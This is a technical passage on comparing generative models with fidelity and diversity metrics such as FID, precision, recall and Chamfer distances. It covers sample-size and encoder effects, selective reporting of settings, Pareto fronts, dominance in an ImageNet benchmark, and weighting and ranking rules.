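One model can have a lower FID than another at the usual 50,000 generated samples but a higher FID with unlimited samples. Chong and Forsyth found that the FID ranking of two separately trained GANs of the same design depended on the number of samples, N. They recommend computing FID on 15 subsets of different sizes, plotting the scores against 1/N, fitting a straight line and reading off its value at 1/N = 0, which estimates the FID for unlimited samples.

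Stein and colleagues are less worried, pointing out that the penalty can't affect a ranking if it is about the same for every model. They also found that FID ranks models almost exactly as the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) does. KID compares the similarity of pictures within each set with their similarity across the two sets, and its sampling errors average out to zero. On their samples from DiT-XL/2, the extrapolated score still fell as they added pictures, so extrapolation reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

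The number of samples affects a ranking only when two models score close together. Five generators that appeared in two separate 2026 evaluations kept their order, apart from a tie, with 50,000 and with 100,000 samples. But many claims of progress on ImageNet rest on a few tenths of a point of FID, and at that margin a modest difference in the number of samples could decide which model wins.

The number of images affects FID much more when sets are small. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports FID for patient groups of very different sizes, using features from a network trained on radiology images. With the generator and the pool of images fixed, FID was 12% higher for 150 images than for 600, and 25% higher for 60. KID changed by half a percent or less on average. A table of FID by group would therefore make a generator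 look worse on smaller groups even if it generated their images just as well.

Using more samples can also lower a score that should not change. In the test with real photographs, symmetric precision at k = 1 fell from 0.50 with 10,000 photographs to 0.17 with 50,000. Part of this metric is the share of generated pictures whose own ball contains a reference photograph. With 50,000 generated pictures and 10,000 references, the nearest neighbour of a generated picture is a reference only about one time in six, or 0.17. Generating more pictures would therefore improve a model's FID but lower its symmetric precision.

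In the same test, Chamfer-Coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56 as the number of samples grew, while recall stayed at about 0.5. Vashist and colleagues count this in favour of Chamfer distance because a denser set covers the photographs better. This sensitivity is a drawback for comparing models, since the score changed with the number of samples even though the imaginary generator was equally perfect at every size.

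Räisä and colleagues tested how dataset size affects all twelve fidelity and diversity metrics in their study. The real points were spread evenly through one cube and the generated points through another of the same size, shifted so that the two cubes shared a fifth of their volume. The number of points grew from 100 to 10,000. A metric passed if its score varied by no more than 0.05 once there were more than 1,000 points.

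All twelve metrics failed when the real and generated sets grew together, and many scores were still changing at around 10,000 points. When the real set stayed at 1,000 points and only the generated set grew, the scores of four fidelity metrics settled (improved precision, density, integrated α-precision and probabilistic precision), but those of the diversity metrics did not.

The researchers also wanted every metric to end up near 0.2, the shared volume, and none did. This second requirement is harsh because in 64 dimensions, two cubes that share a fifth of their volume differ by a shift of only 2.5% of a side in each direction, which barely affects the distances between points. The scores' failure to settle is more worrying for people who work with tables, because dropping rows with missing values changes the size of the dataset and therefore the scores.

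### The encoder

Changing the encoder can reverse a ranking. RAR-XL has a better FID than the 250-step DiT-XL/2 (1.19 against 1.92) but a much worse FD-DINOv2 (263 against 109). Both comparisons use the same generated pictures, reference photographs and formula, so the encoder alone accounts for the reversal. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between runs.

To see what each encoder responds to, Stein and colleagues highlighted the parts of a picture that most affect the Fréchet distance. With Inception, the highlights usually fell on a single object that resembled one of the ImageNet classes, and in portraits they often missed the face. With DINOv2, they covered the main object and the overall structure. This is a reason to trust DINOv2 more, though their human experiment took place before RAR-XL existed, so it can't settle which model in this pair is better.

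The distance formula matters much less than the encoder. With the encoder fixed, Stein and colleagues got essentially the same ranking from the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance.

The name "FD-DINOv2" doesn't specify which of the several sizes of DINOv2 was used. Stein and colleagues recommend the second largest, which took about 15 minutes to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with 85 minutes for the largest. Vashist and colleagues used the largest, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

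Choosing an encoder is harder for data that look nothing like photographs. Naeem and colleagues scored generated handwritten digits and spectrograms (images of sound) of generated spoken digits, using one encoder trained on ImageNet and another with random weights. Density on the handwritten digits was 0.047 with the trained encoder and 0.491 with the random one, and coverage on the spoken digits was 0.020 with the trained encoder and 0.653 with the random one. They considered the higher scores more sensible because the handwritten digits looked good and the recordings included many different digits. However, the trained encoder produced 4,096 features and the random one 64, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

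### The reference set and the image files

A smaller reference set mostly changes the scores, not the ranking. Stein and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with 50,000 training images instead of the full 1.3 million that most papers use. FID rose slightly for most of the ImageNet models they tested, and the ranking stayed the same.

The mix of pictures in the reference set matters more. When Vashist and colleagues skewed a set of real photographs towards 100 ImageNet classes, its FID rose from 0.76 to 7.72 by the time those classes made up half of the set. Swapping the evaluated and reference sets doesn't change FID, so a perfect generator with balanced classes would score about as badly against a reference set with this imbalance. A mediocre generator with the same imbalance could beat it.

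The way images are resized can also affect the score. When Stein and colleagues shrank a collection of face photographs, the choice between two standard resizing methods changed the FID of one GAN by 1.0. On ImageNet, a similar choice made almost no difference. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) warns that the resizing method can change which model, or which saved version of a model, a researcher selects.

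In the same paper, applying JPEG compression to the output of a GAN trained on JPEG images improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48. Compression discards detail, so it can't have made the pictures better. It probably gave them the same faint compression traces as the reference images.

### How often the order changes

The 32 entries in the ImageNet benchmark form 496 pairs. Vashist and colleagues published their results under several settings, so it is possible to count how many pairs swap places when one setting changes:

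| Change | Score | Pairs that swap, out of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| k from 1 to 3 | Precision | 2 |
| k from 1 to 3 | Recall | 3 |
| Features no longer scaled to equal length (k = 3) | Precision | 26 |
| Features no longer scaled to equal length (k = 3) | Recall | 0 |
| Inception to DINOv2 | Fréchet distance | 120 |

Raising k from 1 to 3 roughly doubles most of the precision and recall scores but barely changes their order, while changing the encoder reverses the order of almost a quarter of the pairs. The published scores have only two decimals, so ties may hide some swaps.

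Without scaling, BigGAN's precision at k = 3 rises from 0.29 to 0.46, and it beats 9 rivals instead of 2. This may be because BigGAN's pictures have short feature vectors, which would put them near the centre of the cloud and inside many balls, like the tiny sphere that scored a precision of 1.

Removing scaling also reverses the order of some pairs of models under Chamfer-Fidelity, at least when their scores are close. BigGAN is behind one-step IMM with scaling (81.82 against 80.50, at k = 1) but marginally ahead without it (43.30 against 43.40).

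### Choosing the settings that win

An author who can choose the settings freely can lengthen a list of wins, for example by reporting the same metric at several settings that rank the models in the same order. A model that wins on precision at k = 1 will almost certainly win at k = 3, so reporting both adds a win but almost no evidence.

People can also look for a setting that changes the order of the models and report only the scores from that setting. With scaled features and k = 3, the image generator TiTok-L32 has a precision of 0.36 and SiT-XL/2 has 0.44. Without scaling, TiTok-L32 wins by 0.48 to 0.47. Someone promoting TiTok-L32 could skip the scaling and truthfully report the win, and few readers would ask about that step.

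Choosing between just two settings per metric can greatly increase a model's chance of winning most of the metrics. If two models are equally good and are compared on eight independent metrics, each has a 14% chance of winning six or more. Suppose one model's developer tries two settings for each metric and keeps the better result. If the two results are independent, that model's chance of winning each metric rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and its chance of winning six or more rises to 68%.

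Real settings are related, so the true gain would be smaller. It would be close to zero when choosing between two values of k and much larger when choosing between two encoders. A developer can get this gain unintentionally by running two software packages and keeping the one whose numbers look right. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

### What a fixed default does

A standard value stops authors from adjusting a setting to get the result they want, but only if there is a single standard, and authors can often choose among several. The paper that introduced improved precision used k = 3 and 50,000 samples. Stein and colleagues used k = 5 and 10,000 samples, which they called standard, while Vashist and colleagues used k = 1 in their main table. For FID, Chong and Forsyth noted that some papers used 50,000 samples and others 10,000.

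Some defaults are also better justified than others. Naeem and colleagues derived their settings for coverage from the score of a perfect model, but found no stated principle behind k = 3 and 50,000 samples for precision and recall. In their test, two identical bell curves in 64 dimensions had a precision of only 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. Identical distributions of face photographs gave different scores again.

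Agreeing on a default setting doesn't remove the errors that setting causes. For years nearly all researchers computed FID on Inception features, which left them little room to pick an encoder that improved their scores. But those features favoured GANs over diffusion models whose images people more often mistook for real. A standard sample size has a similar weakness, because the constant K, which determines FID's bias at a given sample size, differs between models.

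## How to compare models with several measures

A fair comparison of generative models depends partly on making most of the choices below before seeing any scores, because a choice made afterwards can favour one model, even by accident.

1. State what the samples are for. Without a purpose, nobody can say how much diversity is worth a loss of fidelity.
2. Choose one fidelity measure and one diversity measure whose known faults don't matter for that purpose. Two measures are enough to show a trade-off, and further ones often repeat the same information.
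3. Fix the metric settings in advance, including the encoder, k, the number of samples and the reference set. Changing only the encoder reversed almost a quarter of the pairs in the 2026 ImageNet benchmark.
4. Score held-out real data in the same way and report the result as a baseline. It shows how much room for improvement is left.
5. Give each model the same tuning budget, because the best of many attempts usually beats the best of a few.
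6. Repeat the runs and report the spread, so that readers can treat tiny gaps as ties.
7. Plot each model's two scores over a range of its settings, because one setting gives only one point on a curve.
8. Look for dominance, which removes models that nobody should choose on those measures.
9. Weigh up the models that remain. This step needs a judgement about how much each measure matters, and by now the judgement affects only a few models.

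### Starting from the purpose

For generated human movement, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues would put diversity first for a game and fidelity first for a rehabilitation clinic. The clinic still has to choose its fidelity measure carefully, because noisy copies of real recordings can have an excellent FID. Measuring sudden changes in joint speed directly from the joint positions would expose the noise. The game developer should not judge variety only by the average distance between pairs of samples, since random output can score higher than real movement. Coverage is safer, perhaps with warping path diversity if timing matters.

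A comparison should also state which kind of diversity it measures. *DIMCIM* (2025) distinguishes two kinds in text-to-image models. One is how varied a model's pictures are when the prompt asks only for a cookie, and the other is whether the model can draw a star-shaped cookie on request. The first matters to someone building a training set from short prompts, and the second to an illustrator who writes detailed prompts.

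Some diversity measures need no reference set. The Vendi Score, for instance, uses only the similarities between generated samples. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) points out that such measures work where no suitable collection of real images exists. *DIMCIM* argues, however, that similarity between pairs of samples doesn't capture real-world diversity. Measures that do use a reference set can credit only the variety that set contains.

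### A checklist for choosing measures

Räisä and colleagues turned the results of their 30 tests into eight questions for anyone designing a comparison.

| Question | Advice |
|---|---|
| Do you want to know whether a model is good, or which model is best? | No current metric can show whether a model is good |
| Does the size of your dataset depend on how you prepared it, such as how you handled missing values? | If so, check how the metrics change with size |
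| Must you detect groups that the model merges, drops or invents? | Prefer improved precision, probabilistic precision and probabilistic recall |
| Must the metric withstand outliers? | Avoid improved precision, improved recall and symmetric precision |
| Must you find a fault in one column among many? | No current metric is suitable |
| Must you tell whole numbers from continuous ones? | No current metric is suitable |
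| Must you separate data on nearby surfaces, as in the test with spheres? | Prefer symmetric precision, integrated α-precision and symmetric recall |
| Could the data have complex shapes, with one set surrounding the other? | Avoid precision cover, and prefer integrated β-recall for diversity |

If several metrics survive, they advise computing all of them to see whether they lead to the same conclusion.

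Suppose a hospital wants synthetic patient records, worries about losing a rare disease, and has some extreme values in its data. Its answer to the third question leads to improved precision and the probabilistic pair. The fourth question rules out improved precision, leaving probabilistic precision and recall. If the hospital also answers yes to the seventh question, no pair meets all its needs, because the probabilistic pair failed the test with spheres. The symmetric pair passed that test, but each of its metrics failed three of the four purpose tests on merged, dropped or invented groups.

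The last two questions are hard to answer because nobody can look at data in 64 dimensions and see whether one set surrounds another. A more practical check is to damage real data on purpose. The hospital could remove patients with the rare disease from one half of its records, score that half against the other, and see whether the diversity score is lower than it is for two undamaged halves. If it isn't, the measure can't detect the fault the hospital cares about.

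The checklist also leaves out copying and the choice of encoder. A comparison of image or motion models needs a decision on both.

### When a gap is a tie

A written plan for steps 3 to 6 can be short. It might name the encoder and its size, k, 50,000 samples per model, a held-out set of real examples for the baseline, 20 tuning attempts per model and three runs of each final model. The baseline should use as many real examples as there are samples from each model.

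The spread between runs determines which gaps to take seriously. In the ImageNet benchmark by Vashist and colleagues, iMF-XL/2 and JiT-H tuned on Inception features are best treated as tied on Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage, rather than as a trade-off in which each wins one measure. Their fidelity scores are 61.67 and 61.71, and their coverage scores are 54.47 and 54.45. The standard deviations for fidelity over three runs are 0.10 and 0.04, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the gap of 0.04. The coverage gap of 0.02 is about one standard error.

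Those runs repeated only the sampling, so someone comparing training methods also needs to retrain the models.

### Curves instead of points

*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a useful definition for step 7. A trained generator θ with sampling setting a has an expected quality U(θ, a) and an expected diversity V(θ, a). Trying every allowed setting gives the set of trade-offs that the generator can reach:

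P(θ) = {(U(θ, a), V(θ, a)) : a is an allowed setting}

A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting gives both higher quality and higher diversity. The Pareto-optimal points form the generator's Pareto front, and a better generator has a front that lies further out.

The earlier bell-curve example shows why the whole curve matters. Model A is the generator from that example, centred on the real mean. Model B is identical except that all its samples are half a unit too large. Fidelity and diversity are defined as before.

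| Guidance strength | Fidelity, A | Diversity, A | Fidelity, B | Diversity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 86% | 98% |
| 1.75 | 95% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| 4 | over 99% | 83% | 98% | 78% |
| 8 | over 99% | 68% | over 99% | 62% |

The curves show that A is better than B for every user, but publishing each model's results at a single strength can make the two seem to suit different users. Suppose A's developers publish results at strength 1 and B's at strength 4. B then has the better fidelity (98% against 89%) and A the better diversity (99% against 78%). But at a strength of about 2.7, A also reaches 98% fidelity, and its diversity is 90% against B's 78%.

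In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) drew such curves for seven image generators. Four generate images from text alone and belong to one family of latent diffusion models, from version 1.5 to the newer XL and XL-Turbo. The other three also take an image as input. The researchers varied the guidance strength and a filter that generates several images per prompt and keeps those that match it best. For some models, they also varied how many similar images the model retrieves as examples, or how strongly it compresses the input image.

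They measured consistency with the prompt by having a language model write questions about what the picture should contain and a second model answer them from the picture. They measured diversity using recall and the similarity among ten pictures made from the same prompt. They measured realism using precision and the similarity between generated and real pictures for the same prompt.

Realism and consistency could improve together, but diversity fell as either improved. Among the text-only models, XL-Turbo was best for realism and XL for consistency, while the older versions 1.5 and 2.1 were better for diversity. On photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, version 1.5, the oldest, was on the Pareto front in every region. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that no model is best and that the choice should depend on the application.

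These generators are now old, and the study's results are subject to the faults of precision and recall. The comparison is also uneven, because XL-Turbo has no guidance setting and the researchers could vary only its filter. But the method also works for newer models. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) varies the guidance strength of the newer generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 and compares the curves of different sampling methods. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) does the same for text, where the usual setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Raising the temperature increased variety but reduced quality, while the paper's own form of guidance lost less quality for the same variety.

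Changing a setting can improve two measures at once or trade one for the other. *SSG* (2026) plots FID against the Inception Score for an image generator as guidance increases. Both improve at first, but past a certain point the Inception Score keeps rising while FID gets sharply worse. Guidance weaker than that point is worse on both measures, so only stronger settings involve a trade-off.

Some papers summarize a curve by the area under it, which is again a single number. *Letting Trajectories Spread* (2025) reports that its method has the largest area under the precision-recall curve at every guidance strength, but that its curves are better placed at most strengths, not all. The area hides such exceptions. If two curves cross, the one with the smaller area may still be better in the region a user needs. Every paper here since 2025 that draws curves also proposes its own method and finds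 that method's curve on top, so a reader should check that the rival methods had an equally thorough search.

### Dominance in the ImageNet table

Most of the 32 entries in the benchmark by Vashist and colleagues appear at their default settings only, so the table can show dominance between points but not between curves. On precision and recall, five entries are undominated:

| Generator | Precision (higher is better) | Recall (higher) | Chamfer-Fidelity (lower) | Chamfer-Coverage (lower) | Network passes |
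|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H, SIM | 0.35 | 0.38 | 52.02 | 51.83 | 1 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 0.29 | 0.41 | 55.84 | 52.25 | 250 |
| pMF-H, Inception | 0.26 | 0.42 | 57.52 | 52.94 | 1 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 0.19 | 0.44 | 63.62 | 54.89 | 8 |
| IMM, 4 steps | 0.16 | 0.45 | 67.01 | 55.63 | 4 |

"SIM" and "Inception" are the Fréchet targets on which developers tuned pMF-H. Each row has lower precision and higher recall than the row above. For each of the other 27 entries, one of these five is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, SiT-XL/2 with REPA beats JiT-H (precision 0.27, recall 0.40) on both.

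Two-step IMM may be a sixth model that no other model dominates. Its printed recall is the same as four-step IMM's, but the researchers say its recall is the highest of all. If so, the difference was lost in rounding, and four-step IMM doesn't dominate it.

The SIM version of pMF-H has the best score on both Chamfer measures, so it is the only undominated model on that pair. Someone who trusts those two measures can choose it without deciding how much fidelity matters relative to coverage. It also needs only one network pass, so including speed as a measure would not change the result.

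That conclusion has two caveats. The reference pictures come from the ImageNet training set, so a generator that copied its training data would do even better on both Chamfer distances. The winner therefore needs a separate check for copying. The two distances also rank the entries similarly, which makes it easier to find a single undominated model. They order only 35 of the 496 pairs of entries differently, compared with 151 for precision and recall.

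The precision and recall result lets a reader drop the 27 dominated entries at their published settings, but not name a best model among the remaining five without stating a purpose. IMM is among the five only because of its recall, which can be high merely because a model's samples are scattered. Its Chamfer-Coverage is also worse than that of the other three models, so a cautious reader would look at its pictures before counting it as the most diverse.

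The benchmark includes results for two values of k, with and without scaling the features to equal length. The SIM version of pMF-H has the best Chamfer pair in all four versions. On precision and recall, the first three rows of the table are always undominated, but the IMM entries change:

| k | Features scaled | Undominated IMM entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 8 and 4 steps |
| 1 | No | 8 and 4 steps |
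| 3 | Yes | 8 and 2 steps |
| 3 | No | 4 steps |

Except in exact ties, adding measures can lengthen the list but not shorten it. Using all six quality measures leaves the same five entries. Adding the number of network passes brings in two-step IMM and JiT-H, which uses 99 passes compared with 250 for SiT-XL/2.

### Stated weights and thresholds

A company that has to pick one generator needs some way of choosing among the five. The most direct is a weighted average of precision and recall, with the weights stated in advance. It is then easy to calculate how far the weight can move before the winner changes:

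| Weight on precision | Highest weighted average |
|---|---|
| Below 23% | IMM, 4 steps |
| 23% to 25% | pMF-H, Inception |
| 25% to 33% | SiT-XL/2 with REPA |
| Above 33% | pMF-H, SIM |

Someone who values precision and recall equally can choose the SIM version of pMF-H with some confidence, because the weight on precision would have to fall from 50% to about 33% before another model won. The boundaries are rough because precision and recall are rounded to two decimals, and the one at 33% could lie anywhere between 22% and 44%. Although no model dominates eight-step IMM, it never comes first, because at every weight another model has a higher average.

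The weights also assume that 0.01 of precision and 0.01 of recall mean the same amount of quality, which nobody has shown.

If several measures overlap, Rofin and colleagues suggest splitting the weight of a single measure among them. In a table with three fidelity measures and one diversity measure, each fidelity measure would get a weight of 1/3 and the diversity measure a weight of 1. Adding a fourth fidelity measure would then leave the balance between fidelity and diversity unchanged.

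Minimum thresholds work well when the intended use has a clear requirement. A user who needs a recall of at least 0.40 and wants the highest precision would choose SiT-XL/2 with REPA. If the generator must also work in one pass, the user would choose pMF-H tuned on Inception features. But a threshold can exclude a model over a small difference. The SIM version of pMF-H has by far the highest precision but misses the recall limit by 0.02, so the user should have a reason for setting the limit at 0.40 rather than 0.38.

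A softer version measures how far each model falls short of the minimum and gives no credit for exceeding it. Rofin and colleagues tried this with a minimum score of 0.95 on the GLUE language-understanding leaderboard. It gave the same winner as the ordinary average and four of the same top five, but the two full rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of −0.08. The choice of rule can therefore change much of the ranking without changing the winner.

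### Harmonic means of normalised scores

In *Single Motion Diffusion*, Raab, Leibovitch and colleagues (2023) wanted a score that favours models that balance fidelity and diversity. Their generator, SinMDM, learns from a single recorded movement and produces variations on it. A model can score well on fidelity by repeating the recording, or on diversity by departing from it, but neither result is useful.

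They divide each score by the metric's maximum, so that the best possible value becomes 1. If the metric has no known maximum, they divide by the 90th percentile of the scores in the comparison. For metrics where lower is better, they first subtract the score from that maximum. They then take the harmonic mean of the E normalised scores:

harmonic mean = E / (1/s₁ + … + 1/s_E)

A low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the ordinary average is 0.5.

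The percentile makes a model's score depend on its rivals. These are the published results for one dance recording, together with the harmonic means that the same formula gives without the model acRNN:

| Model | Coverage | Global diversity | Local diversity | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without acRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionTexture | 84.6% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| MotionTexture (single) | 100% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
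| acRNN | 11.6% | 5.63 | 6.69 | 0.30 | |
| Ganimator | 97.2% | 1.29 | 1.19 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| SinMDM | 98.1% | 1.55 | 1.12 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Coverage here is the share of short stretches of the original movement that the model reproduces. acRNN reproduces hardly any of them, and its very high diversity scores come from straying far from the recording. Those scores set the scale for every model, so removing acRNN raises SinMDM's score from 0.39 to 1.00, although SinMDM's movements are the same.

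The order can change too. If the fifth model had a global diversity of 1.00 and a local diversity of 8.00, instead of acRNN's scores, Ganimator would lead SinMDM by 0.46 to 0.45. Dividing by a larger number would shrink every model's local diversity, the measure on which Ganimator is ahead, and the harmonic mean gives the most influence to the smallest scores. Average ranks also depend on the other entries in this way, but Arrow's theorem does not make that dependence unavoidable for a rule that uses scores. Fixed reference points avoid it, for example by setting the real-data baseline to 1 and a deliberately poor model to 0 for every comparison.

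Negative scores cause a worse problem. A model that is far above the percentile on a metric where lower is better gets a normalised score below zero, and Raab and colleagues accept this as valid. But the harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5 is 13.5, while three scores of 0.9 give only 0.9. The formula can rate a bad model far above a good one, so anyone who uses it should make sure all the scores are positive.

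### Rankings that leave some pairs unordered

Another option is a partial ranking, which can leave some pairs of models unordered. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) do this for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. They rank one optimizer above another only if it dominates the other, and leave the pair unordered if the criteria conflict.

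They compared three optimizers on eight training tasks, measuring the lowest error within a time limit and the time taken to reach a given error. Each task gave one partial ranking. They then scored how central each partial ranking was among the eight, with higher scores for rankings that the other tasks support better. The most typical ranking scored 0.65 and the least typical 0.29. The least typical came from training a network to write like *War and Peace* one character at a time, where the simplest optimizer beat the other two, which are refinements of it.

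Generative models could replace the optimizers in this comparison, and image collections could replace the tasks. An outlier like the *War and Peace* task would show that a ranking on one collection may not hold on others. An average over the collections would hide that outlier.

This approach leaves many pairs of models unordered. In the ImageNet benchmark, that happens to 151 of the 496 pairs (about 30%) with precision and recall, and to 35 (7%) with the Chamfer pair of measures. A scientific paper may be right to report these pairs as unordered, but a company that has to buy one generator will still need weights, thresholds or a direct test.

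### When people or a task should decide

Räisä and colleagues point out that anyone who can measure the real target doesn't need a metric that stands in for it. Metrics are still useful for shortening the list of candidates until the real measurement is practical. Human judges would need 496 comparisons to cover every pair of the 32 ImageNet entries, but only 10 to cover every pair of the five undominated ones.

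Human judgement should decide between the remaining models when people will look at the samples and the models differ mainly in realism. Raab and colleagues asked users to compare SinMDM with two rivals, with eight movements per pair of models and ten users per movement. The users preferred SinMDM, in agreement with the metrics. Studies of that size can reliably separate models only when the preference is clear. Even with 80 independent votes, the votes for two equally good models could split 60% to 40% by chance, and votes about the same movement are not fully independent.

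Variety is harder for people to judge, but asking about a particular attribute helps. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* collects human judgements of diversity in particular attributes and uses them to check automatic metrics. A rater may be able to tell which of two sets of pictures shows more kinds of cookie, even if they can't tell whether either set covers the variety in the real world.

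When the samples will be used as input to another program, a downstream task should decide the ranking, such as training a classifier on each generator's samples. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues left out this kind of test because they found it paradoxical that there could be too little data to train a classifier but enough to train a generator. However, synthetic records can replace private ones that can't be shared, even when there are plenty of them. Extra samples can also help when real data is scarce, as they did in most of the rehabilitation exercises in Ismail Fawaz's later thesis.

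A downstream test result applies only to the task and program tested. A generator that helps a land-cover classifier may not help a building detector. If the generated data is meant to protect privacy, a good result also needs a check for copied records, because they would train the program very well.

### Cost and leaderboards

Computing several measures takes little extra computation, because they use the same samples, and those with the same encoder can share its features. With 100,000 generated and 100,000 real images and the features already computed, Vashist and colleagues needed 26 seconds on one graphics processor for FID, 52 for precision and recall together, and 4 for both Chamfer distances.

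Sampling takes most of the compute. Generating 100,000 images with DiT-XL/2 at each of five guidance strengths, using 250 steps per image, would take 125 million passes through the network. A sweep with 10,000 images at each strength needs only 12.5 million. The evaluator can then generate 100,000 images at the one or two best settings. The evaluator must keep the sweep scores separate from the full-size scores, since the number of samples affects both FID and coverage.

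Where equal tuning of the training settings is unaffordable, the developers can at least report how many attempts each model had.

A leaderboard has to list its entries in some order. It can sort them by one weighted score if it states the weights, marks the undominated models, and lets readers change the weights and sort again. A single number is also fine for tracking one model through training, to check whether today's version is better than yesterday's, with a full comparison coming later.

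Developers can make later comparisons easier by publishing the features of their samples. DINOv2's largest version produces 1,536 numbers per image, so the features of 100,000 images take up about 600 megabytes. Anyone could then add a measure that uses those features, or change k, without generating new images.
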